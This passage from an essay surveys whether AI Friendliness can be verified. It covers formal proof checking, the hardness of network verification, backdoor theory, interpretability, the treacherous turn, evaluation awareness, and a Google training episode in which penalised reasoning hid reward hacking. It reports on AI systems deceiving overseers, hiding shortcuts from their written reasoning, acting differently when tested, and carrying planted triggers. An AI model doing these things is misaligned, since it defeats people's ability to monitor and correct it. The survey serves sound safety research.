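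The Lean and Mathlib communities published a certificate of correctness, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code on their own machines and obtained the same proof file. Several kernels, including con-leche, had also accepted the proof. These kernels were written in different programming languages and checked an exported copy that could not run code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations it depends on.

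Rubinstein ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, and Claude had also written con-leche, so the same family of AI helped with the proof, one of the checkers and one of the checks. That would be worrying if the case rested on that checker and that check alone, but other people had written other checkers, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an example in which independence was harder to achieve. Anthropic had produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the mathematician who wrote the piece to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a bigger one.

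The checkers all rely on Lean's axioms. Logicians had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory, with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, add that both systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Consistency is enough to rule out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if the hypothesis is false, for the same reason that a consistent theory never wrongly proves that a program will keep a safe closed. If the hypothesis were false, a program searching for a violation would eventually find one.

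The certificate came before people could explain the argument. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen steps that it did not prove. A shortened proof followed on 25 November. It had 76,000 lines, which a person could read in about 26 eight-hour days at ten seconds a line.

### What people still had to check

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3.

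That mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure may lead people to the error. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved and the proof looks like success. For example, a theorem that an AI never takes a harmful action would be easy to prove if an error in the definition of "harmful" meant that no action counted. Weak statements are also published without any such error. OpenAI published about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

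For the Riemann hypothesis, people could be unusually confident about what the formal proof established. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit the proof. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

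Other theorems are harder to state. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. This makes sense because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. For Friendliness, a successful proof can instead be evidence that the definition is wrong. If an AI quickly proves that it meets a definition it proposed, that definition may be too easy to meet.

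*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully into a formal language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. It also gives examples of AI translations that changed the meaning. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out only a method that works in every case, so experts can still agree on the translation of one short statement. The result is also less relevant when no written proof needs translating. Alpöge's proof was in Lean from the start, so only the formal statement of the theorem had to match its intended meaning.

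Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that Friendliness has no such short statement. Experts could not settle disputes about a formal version by checking it against an accepted informal one, as they could for a hypothesis that mathematicians had discussed for more than 160 years. Fixing the definition before the AI starts looking for a proof would at least prevent the AI from choosing a definition that makes the proof easy.

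### Whether the regress is special to AI

The regress applies to all knowledge. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By the standards of strict scepticism, he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. But he would then be relying on his own memory and reasoning, which can also fail, so someone who demands certainty would have to doubt even long division.

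Yampolskiy accepts that the regress applies to his own argument, which he says is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". If "probably" is good enough for his argument, he needs a reason why it is not good enough for a proof of safety, and the reason he gives is again the risk of human extinction. That risk justifies demanding a very low chance of error, but he also grants that probabilistic methods can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

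AI does add a problem that mathematicians seldom had to consider, because the prover may be looking for flaws in the verifier. An honest mistake will rarely fit the bugs in two checkers at once, but a capable AI could search for a false proof that does. Kumar could not rule out that his AI had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but he thought the possibility serious enough to justify verified checkers. Because a finished proof does not change, people can also run it through checkers written after the AI handed it over, whose particular bugs the AI had no chance to study.

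## Inspecting a trained neural network

A checker such as Lean's kernel is useful only if somebody has a proof for it to check, and nobody knows how to write a proof that one of today's leading AI systems is Friendly. Much of the older debate assumed that programmers would write an AI's goals into its code, where others could find them, as with Deep Blue's search for winning positions. The developers of a language model instead write the programs that train and run it. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gives better answers, and the weights then determine what the model does. The developers can print out every weight, but they can't say which ones are supposed to make the model Friendly, because they didn't choose any of them for that purpose.

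Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the only way to learn whether someone can trick a model into revealing dangerous knowledge is to find a trick that works. He adds that the opacity of AI models keeps them out of many financial and safety-critical uses, where a few mistakes could do great harm.

### Concepts that nobody can read

Sotala had expected a similar problem before language models existed. The last premise of his draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* is that an AI's concepts will probably be opaque, "making proper verification impossible". People would have to infer the AI's concepts from its behaviour, just as it has to infer theirs, and many different concepts fit the same behaviour. For example, an AI might use the word "person" normally in every conversation but not count people under anaesthesia as persons. Nobody would notice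 until it had to make a decision about a patient in surgery. Sotala thinks even an AI with mostly correct concepts might destroy humanity if its concept of time differed from ours.

A commenter on the draft objected that Google Maps takes people where they want to go without any deep grasp of their concepts. Language models have since strengthened this objection, because they learn from human writing and use most human concepts very well. This counts against Sotala's premise that an AI would most likely mislearn those concepts. But his point about verification still holds, because a model that uses a word correctly in a million normal cases may still misuse it in an unusual one. A model may also understand a concept perfectly without acting on it. Calling verification impossible is still too strong, since how opaque a network is depends partly on the tools people have for inspecting it.

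### Why exact checking is hard

Even with a clear specification, a trained network can be very hard to check. Many networks are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise, it is off and outputs 0.

Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two units. Unit A outputs *x* − *y* if that is positive, unit B outputs *y* − *x* if that is positive, and the network's output is A + B. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. For each combination of on and off, the network reduces to a simple formula:

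| Unit A | Unit B | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | *x* is larger | *x* − *y*, at most 1 |
| Off | On | *y* is larger | *y* − *x*, at most 1 |
| Off | Off | *x* and *y* are equal | 0 |
| On | On | Never | None |

A third unit would make eight combinations, and each further unit doubles the number. The imaginary supercomputer that started work at the Big Bang could have finished a network of at most 118 units by now.

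In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that breaks even a simple requirement is NP-complete, which means there is probably no shortcut that always works. The reason is that ReLU units can imitate logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes *a* + *b* − 1 outputs 1 only when *a* and *b* are both true, and 1 − *a* turns true into false. A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, and finding an input that makes it output 1 solves the puzzle. A proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one for every puzzle, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

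Keeping the network small doesn't help if it runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves this for networks only four units wide. Even estimating their worst output to within less than 0.25 is NP-hard (at least as hard as those puzzles) if the number of rounds is limited, and undecidable if it isn't.

Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position draws on only one other at a time. It proves that checking whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The check is hard because a small transformer can count to very large numbers, so the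 shortest text it accepts may have a length like 2^(2^10), a number with 309 digits.

Nobody will ever type such a text, and real models can process only a limited amount at once. If the length has a practical limit, anyone can confirm that a proposed text is bad by running the model on it. Finding a bad text is then no harder than solving an NP-complete problem, although no known algorithm solves those efficiently in every case.

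### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines such results into a trilemma. A verifier can be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it approves every aligned one) or fast. It can have any two of these properties, but not all three. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may take exponential time. Benchmarks are fast, but some systems that score well on them may be misaligned.

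Bounding methods are sound and fast but often inconclusive. In the two-unit network, A and B are each at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the limit of 1 because the method doesn't account for the fact that A and B are never on together. Dividing the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares and bounding the output on each proves the limit. With 1,000 inputs, though, halving each input's range would produce 2^1,000 boxes.

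Agarwal supports the trilemma with two theorems. One applies Katz and colleagues' NP-hardness result, along with Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal grants that deployed language models are not such systems, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. The other theorem is that a sound and fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs and must therefore reject some aligned systems. Agarwal thinks this would hold even if NP-complete problems were easy. But the proof assumes that the verifier only tests the network on inputs and never reads its weights. If NP-complete problems were easy, a verifier that read the weights could quickly give the right answer for every network, at least for requirements as simple as those Katz and colleagues considered.

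Agarwal's own example shows how much the choice of tests matters. A system outputs 1 for every input above a hidden threshold, and it is aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. A single test at 0.05 would distinguish them, and it gives the wrong answer only if the threshold is exactly 0.05. The proof places the limit in a gap between the tests by choosing it after the verifier has chosen them, whereas a real verifier would know the specification first.

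Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A bounding method certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but an exact solver could easily check the same network. Each unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so the solver would not have to check 2^32 cases. The network may also not meet the requirement, since it was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid, in which case the verifier was right not to certify it.

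Gumbau Mezquita derives the same trilemma for finite systems from his claim that checking them can be PSPACE-hard. His version is also about verifiers that must handle every system.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (*The Alignment Trap*, 2025) goes much further and calls alignment through machine learning a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, and Yao thinks that making the result safe would require examples that only such a list could provide. This is a contradiction only if learning has to be perfect. A child can learn to recognise dogs from a few dozen examples and still be wrong about an unusual breed.

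Yao offers five lines of mathematical argument. The one that bears most directly on verification is a theorem that deciding whether an AI is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true in every case. The proof uses much the same connection with logic as the one for ReLU networks. Yao says the result also covers AIs that are allowed to fail occasionally, and that society will demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion, a rate at which the problem is still hard.

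The proof doesn't support that. An AI that receives *m* yes-or-no inputs has 2^*m* possible input combinations. If all are equally likely, the lowest nonzero failure rate is 1 in 2^*m*, and the theorem covers only tolerances below this rate. One in a billion is below it only if the AI has 29 inputs or fewer, and a computer can then try every combination, since there are at most 537 million. At that tolerance, the theorem doesn't cover an AI with 100 inputs. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the AI fails less than once in a billion times.

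Yao argues more convincingly that the worst case matters because a capable AI with bad goals will look for the rare situations where its safeguards fail. A low failure rate on random inputs is weak evidence that such an AI is safe.

Another theorem is that safe networks take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost certainly miss them. The proof starts with a safe network and finds a small change to its weights that reduces its safety margin. But if the margin is larger than necessary, the network remains safe after any small enough change. In the two-unit network, the output stays below 1.1 when every weight and constant changes by up to 0.01. If safety requires only an output below 2, all the networks within that range are safe too, and together they take up volume.

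Yao also calculates that perfectly safe behaviour is astronomically rare, but this result depends on the assumption that exactly one possible behaviour is safe. In a simulation of 50,000 random simple policies, about one in 270 (0.372%) had a hazard below Yao's threshold of 1%, and developers do not choose which policy to deploy at random.

### What present tools can verify

Verification that is hard in the worst case may still be easy for the network developers want to use. Programs for solving logic puzzles routinely handle industrial problems with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it so that bounding methods give tight results. This is the closest machine learning comes to Yudkowsky's advice to choose a program that one can prove things about.

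Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Later tools have verified image classifiers with millions of weights, but only for narrow requirements, for example that tiny changes to the pixels of a particular picture won't change its label. Agarwal considers exact solvers practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. The largest language models have a trillion weights or more.

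Verifying a network is hard partly because of its size and partly because the property to be checked must be stated precisely. Researchers can state precisely that a network's output label stays the same, but nobody can yet write "the answer does not manipulate the reader" as a condition on numbers.

### Behaviour that somebody has hidden

A network can also be hard to check because someone has deliberately hidden a mechanism in it, which security researchers call a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, perhaps in the amount requested. An input that activates a backdoor is called a trigger.

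They prove two theorems. The first applies to any classifier and assumes that the bank can submit applications and see the decisions but cannot inspect the network itself. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one application on which the backdoored network and the original differ. The second assumes that the bank can see every weight and all the training data. Even then, no efficient method can tell whether the network contains a backdoor noticeably better than guessing.

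The second theorem covers only two simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends such results to deep networks.

Both theorems depend on cryptographic assumptions. The first requires digital signatures that nobody can forge. The second requires certain problems to be hard to solve, such as finding short distances in many-dimensional grids or a planted group of mutual friends in a huge random social network. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones to protect real data.

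If the assumptions are true, there is no efficient general method for detecting backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this is a serious obstacle to certifying that small changes to an input cannot fool a network. Suppose a training method produces only networks that are robust in this way, but someone can plant undetectable backdoors in them. A sound verifier must reject the backdoored networks, because a small change to any input can trigger the backdoor. If the verifier is also efficient, it can't distinguish the clean networks from the backdoored ones, so it must also reject nearly all the clean ones. This is a more serious limitation than NP-completeness because it affects typical networks from that method, not only the hardest ones.

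The bank still has some defences. In the second theorem, the company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so the bank could supply those numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. This works best if the company provides only computing power, and is much harder if the bank also depends on the company's expertise. The bank could also add random noise to several copies of each application and average the decisions, which may cancel the effect of a few altered digits. But a company that expects the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. Training the network a little further may not help either, since backdoors of the first type can survive it.

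### Flaws that arise in training

People who worry about Friendliness are usually more concerned about deceptive alignment than about dishonest contractors. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later, though nobody planted this behaviour. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats this as a kind of backdoor in which the training process is the attacker and the trigger is any sign that training is over.

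The comparison is useful, but ARC admits that it is imperfect. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who knows cryptography and is trying to hide something, whereas ordinary training involves neither that expertise nor that intent. Their theorem therefore rules out a general method of inspection, but it does not show that the flaws of ordinary training are undetectable. ARC still thinks people should take the possibility of concealment seriously in practice, because trained networks are hard to read even when nobody has hidden anything.

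Developers could also check each input for a trigger as it arrives, instead of inspecting the network once in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest network and is then given a random trigger. The attacker builds a second network that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the honest network with a random input or the altered network with the trigger, and has to say which.

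A defender with unlimited computing time nearly always wins if the fraction of inputs on which the two networks differ is small enough. For neural networks, this roughly means much smaller than one divided by the number of weights. The defender trains several new networks to copy the suspect network's outputs on random inputs. These inputs are unlikely to include any on which the two networks differ, so most of the copies learn the honest behaviour. If most of the copies give a different output from the suspect network on the current input, the defender reports a trigger.

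A defender with limited time can still win for types of function that are easy to learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, a class about as expressive as neural networks.

Even the successful defence would probably not work against deception. It relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive AI would reason carefully about when to act. The new networks might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. ARC's more promising suggestion is to use what developers know about how the model was trained. A defender who had the attacker's key could easily find the backdoor, and developers can observe the entire process that produced their model.

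Whether a defender can detect a flaw also depends on how it got into the network. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can affect training only through the labels on the examples. The training procedure then has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same procedure, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the network. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard key.

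This is encouraging because the flaws of ordinary training also come largely from data. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and nobody has these for an AI that is waiting for an opportunity no one has yet seen. Kaneko also assumes that later triggers resemble those in training, and his theorem is about working out the rule for a known backdoor, not discovering that one exists.

### Reading the network's internal workings

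Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. If it succeeded completely, an inspector could work out a model's goals by looking inside it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the steps by which a Claude model reached its answers. For example, when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

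The same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automatic system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to investigate it. Three discovered the objective, using a mixture of interpretability, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This is good evidence that investigators benefit from access to more than a model's answers. But Marks and colleagues could tell the teams whether they were right because they had planted the objective themselves, and nobody can do this for a flaw that arose unnoticed.

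Some researchers have tried to turn such understanding into proof. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that they had trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 that takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number in the list multiplies the total by 64. Someone who understands how the model compares numbers can reason about many lists at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful accounts of how a model worked led to better guarantees of its accuracy.

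The main obstacle to the proofs was the unexplained part of the model. A proof must allow for each small, apparently patternless error, and these allowances add up as one step of the model's computation feeds into the next. A language model has far more steps and unexplained parts. The proofs also concern average accuracy, so a guarantee of 99% accuracy would still allow a disaster in the remaining 1% of cases.

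Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has come to doubt that the field can deliver guarantees. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he does not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of checking the safety of superintelligent systems. His reasons include that the methods make mistakes, that researchers have no known right answers to check their results against, and that it is hard to prove that deception is absent. A search that finds no deceptive plan is less conclusive than one that finds a plan, because the inspector may have looked in the wrong place.

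Nanda still thinks the work is worth doing, as one layer of defence among several. A sufficiently intelligent AI could recognise a behavioural test and give perfect answers, but its internal activity may still reveal something that the answers do not. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity from labelled examples, such as activity recorded while the model was or was not discussing something dangerous. Probes need little enough computing power to run all the time, but they are reliable only for patterns resembling those in the examples.

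Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda regards the most ambitious vision of interpretability as "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said that his team had accordingly stopped aiming to understand models completely and would prefer tasks where researchers can measure success on existing models. He drew on Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet detected that it was being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complicated methods.

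## Testing behaviour

Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so developers depend heavily on watching what it does. They observe how it handles a range of tasks, including some that would tempt an AI with bad goals to misbehave. Engineers test most products in much the same way, but an AI, unlike most products, might have a reason to behave better while it is being tested.

### The treacherous turn

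Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and added that experience might make people more confident as the danger grew. In his scenario, clumsy early systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer, so developers conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. This seems true until an AI is strong enough to stop cooperating.

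The argument is really about evidence. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose that developers think a new AI is probably Friendly, but that it might be careless and fail one test in ten, or deceptive and pass every test. It then passes 100 tests:

| Kind of AI | Probability before the tests | Chance of passing all 100 | Probability afterwards |
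|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Careless | 40% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 100% | 16.7% |

The tests were worth doing because they practically ruled out carelessness. But they raised the probabilities of Friendliness and deception by the same factor, so the AI is still five times as likely to be Friendly as deceptive, and passing more tests would not change that ratio.

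This result assumes that a deceptive AI never gives itself away during testing. If it gave itself away in one test out of 1,000 on average, its chance of passing 10,000 tests would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence against deception. The argument also doesn't establish how likely deception was before testing. The 10% in the table is invented, and if the right figure were one in a billion, hardly anyone would worry. That figure has to come from elsewhere, such as an understanding of how training shapes goals.

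The AI doesn't need to recognise tests either, because it could behave well all the time until it was powerful enough to stop. Years of good conduct in real use would then be no better evidence of Friendliness than good conduct in a laboratory.

### How much a clean record proves

Testing has a separate limit that applies even to an AI with no hidden goals. If an AI fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes all *N* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, since a higher rate would probably have produced a failure. This bound is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

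After 30,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000. If people used the AI 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that.

A bound like this is good enough for many products, but it is much less useful when a single failure would be a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure during the next year is below 1%, developers would need about 300 tests for every use they expect that year. At 100 million uses a day, this comes to 11 trillion tests.

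Testers can find rare failures faster by targeting them, for instance with the kinds of request that have caused trouble before. But if they find none, they can't use that result to estimate how often the system fails, because they didn't choose their tests at random.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, the AI could fail on all of them, and the bound on its overall failure rate would be about 1% instead of 0.01%. 30,000 tests that reword 100 scenarios may be worth little more than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is 3%. Likewise, testing more of Vaid's agents individually would have revealed little about how often they cheated in teams.

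Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is an extreme case of changed conditions. People can't safely put an AI in a position to overpower them to see what it does, and a simulation is informative only if the AI treats it as real.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus, while searching for information, reasoned unprompted that it might be taking a test. A year later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often understood their purpose.

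Needham and colleagues measured this ability in nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives the best scores from that study as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

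The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared two successive Anthropic models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's own reporting:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned the test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The model's ability to recognise a test more than tripled, but a count of unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. Neither row shows how often the model thought about being tested while it was working, because asking may prompt the thought and a model that says nothing may still have noticed. *EvalDetectBench* therefore treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound. It measures only the ability to recognise tests, which it distinguishes from the tendency to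 think about them and act accordingly.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on six models, and in each one a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two, but it might only be style, since people often write test questions more neatly than real requests. The paper adds that reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use different measures of awareness, which makes it hard to compare the companies.

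Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 finding by Aranguri and Bloom that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. This is only a correlation, and the tests that are easiest to recognise may also be the easiest to pass. Schoen and colleagues (2025) went further by editing models' written reasoning. Adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly, for example by withholding information. A 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues suggests that what a model has learned about tests during training can make it behave more safely even if it never mentions them.

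A model could behave better in a test than in real use without planning any harm, just as drivers slow down near a speed camera. It might also behave worse in a test if it decides that the situation is fictional and nobody can get hurt. In either case, testers would not be measuring how it behaves in real use.

Recognising only some tests would not protect an AI that misbehaved in the rest. At a recognition rate of 45.5%, it would pass ten tests in a row about four times in 10,000. The more immediate problem is a model that behaves somewhat better when it notices a test, because developers will see better average behaviour than users do.

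### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can look for bad intentions there as well as in the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that made the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Google meant to penalise a model for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, but mistakenly applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well.

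Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same episode, which happened in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

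A model penalised for writing about shortcuts can avoid the penalty by not taking them or by not writing about them. Training rewards both, and the second may be easier to learn.

The change makes reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that none was taken. Suppose that one solution in five takes a shortcut and that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. At the start of the run, 2.7% of the solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would contain one. By the end, 8.3% would. Reading the reasoning would still help, since 20% of all solutions contain a shortcut and the model would still mention nearly two thirds of them. But a reader who relied on the figure from the start of the run would miss three times as many shortcuts as expected.

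Google could measure the unreported shortcuts because they left traces in the solutions. A hidden goal that has not yet affected a model's work leaves no such traces, so nobody could calculate how often the model fails to report it.

Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This removes one cause of concealment, though a model may still be able to control what it writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because no benchmark for the ability existed yet. A model with this ability does not necessarily use it to mislead, but people should treat its reasoning as text the model produces, not as a direct record of how it reached its answer.

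Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to. It did not, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage is reassuring to the extent that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

### When a short test is enough

The case against testing is weaker if the testers already know a lot about how the AI makes decisions. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in that case, a few questions can establish that a robot shares a person's values.

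They assume that the person's values assign each situation a score, which is a weighted sum of known features. The robot scores situations by the same features, perhaps with different weights, and always chooses what is best by its own scores. It is aligned if every plan that is best by its scores is also best by the person's.

In one example, a robot crosses an island on a grid. The person gives 50 points for reaching a green goal and subtracts 1 for each white cell and 50 for each blue cell, which is water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot of this kind. One checks that it prefers going to the goal to visiting more white cells, and the other checks that it prefers white cells to water.

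The method works because each of the person's preferences between two paths is an inequality that the robot's weights have to satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester can leave them out. If the robot's weights satisfy the rest, its choices will be right in every state, including states that were not in the test. The robot's weights can still differ from the person's, because a robot that doubled every score would make the same choices and pass.

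Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can cover infinitely many environments, if a small loss is acceptable. The environments must have the same states and the same human scores, but may differ in which actions are available and what they do. The robot's scores have to be close to the person's, because small differences can add up over time. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and the robot's scores are always within 0.05 of the person's, the person will never lose more than one point in total. The two queries are hard to carry out, because the tester has to build two special environments and read off the robot's complete policy in each, meaning what it would do in every state.

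A more practical version used simulated driving, with a program standing in for the person. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

These theorems assume that the robot's answers reveal its real preferences, so they do not answer Bostrom's argument. A robot with other goals might have a good reason to give the answers people wanted, especially if they would switch it off for giving the wrong ones. The theorems also require the person's values as a list of features and weights, and nobody has such a list for Friendliness. They are best understood as showing that if an AI made decisions in a simple, known way, developers could use a few of its answers to draw conclusions about untested situations.

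Brown and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the tester lacks that knowledge and can only watch what the robot does. No finite number of observations can then prove that the robot is exactly aligned, because a robot that acts at random might happen to do the right thing every time. If half the available actions are right, a random robot will pass 20 observations about once in a million attempts. The proof rules out certainty but not high confidence, so this particular proof is no reason to give up on testing.

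### Searching for a planted goal

Audits are a more active kind of test, in which investigators try to discover whether a model has an unwanted goal. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic planted an objective in a model, and most of the four teams that audited it found the objective. With only four teams and one model, it is hard to judge how reliable such audits are.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for investigators to practise on. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess.

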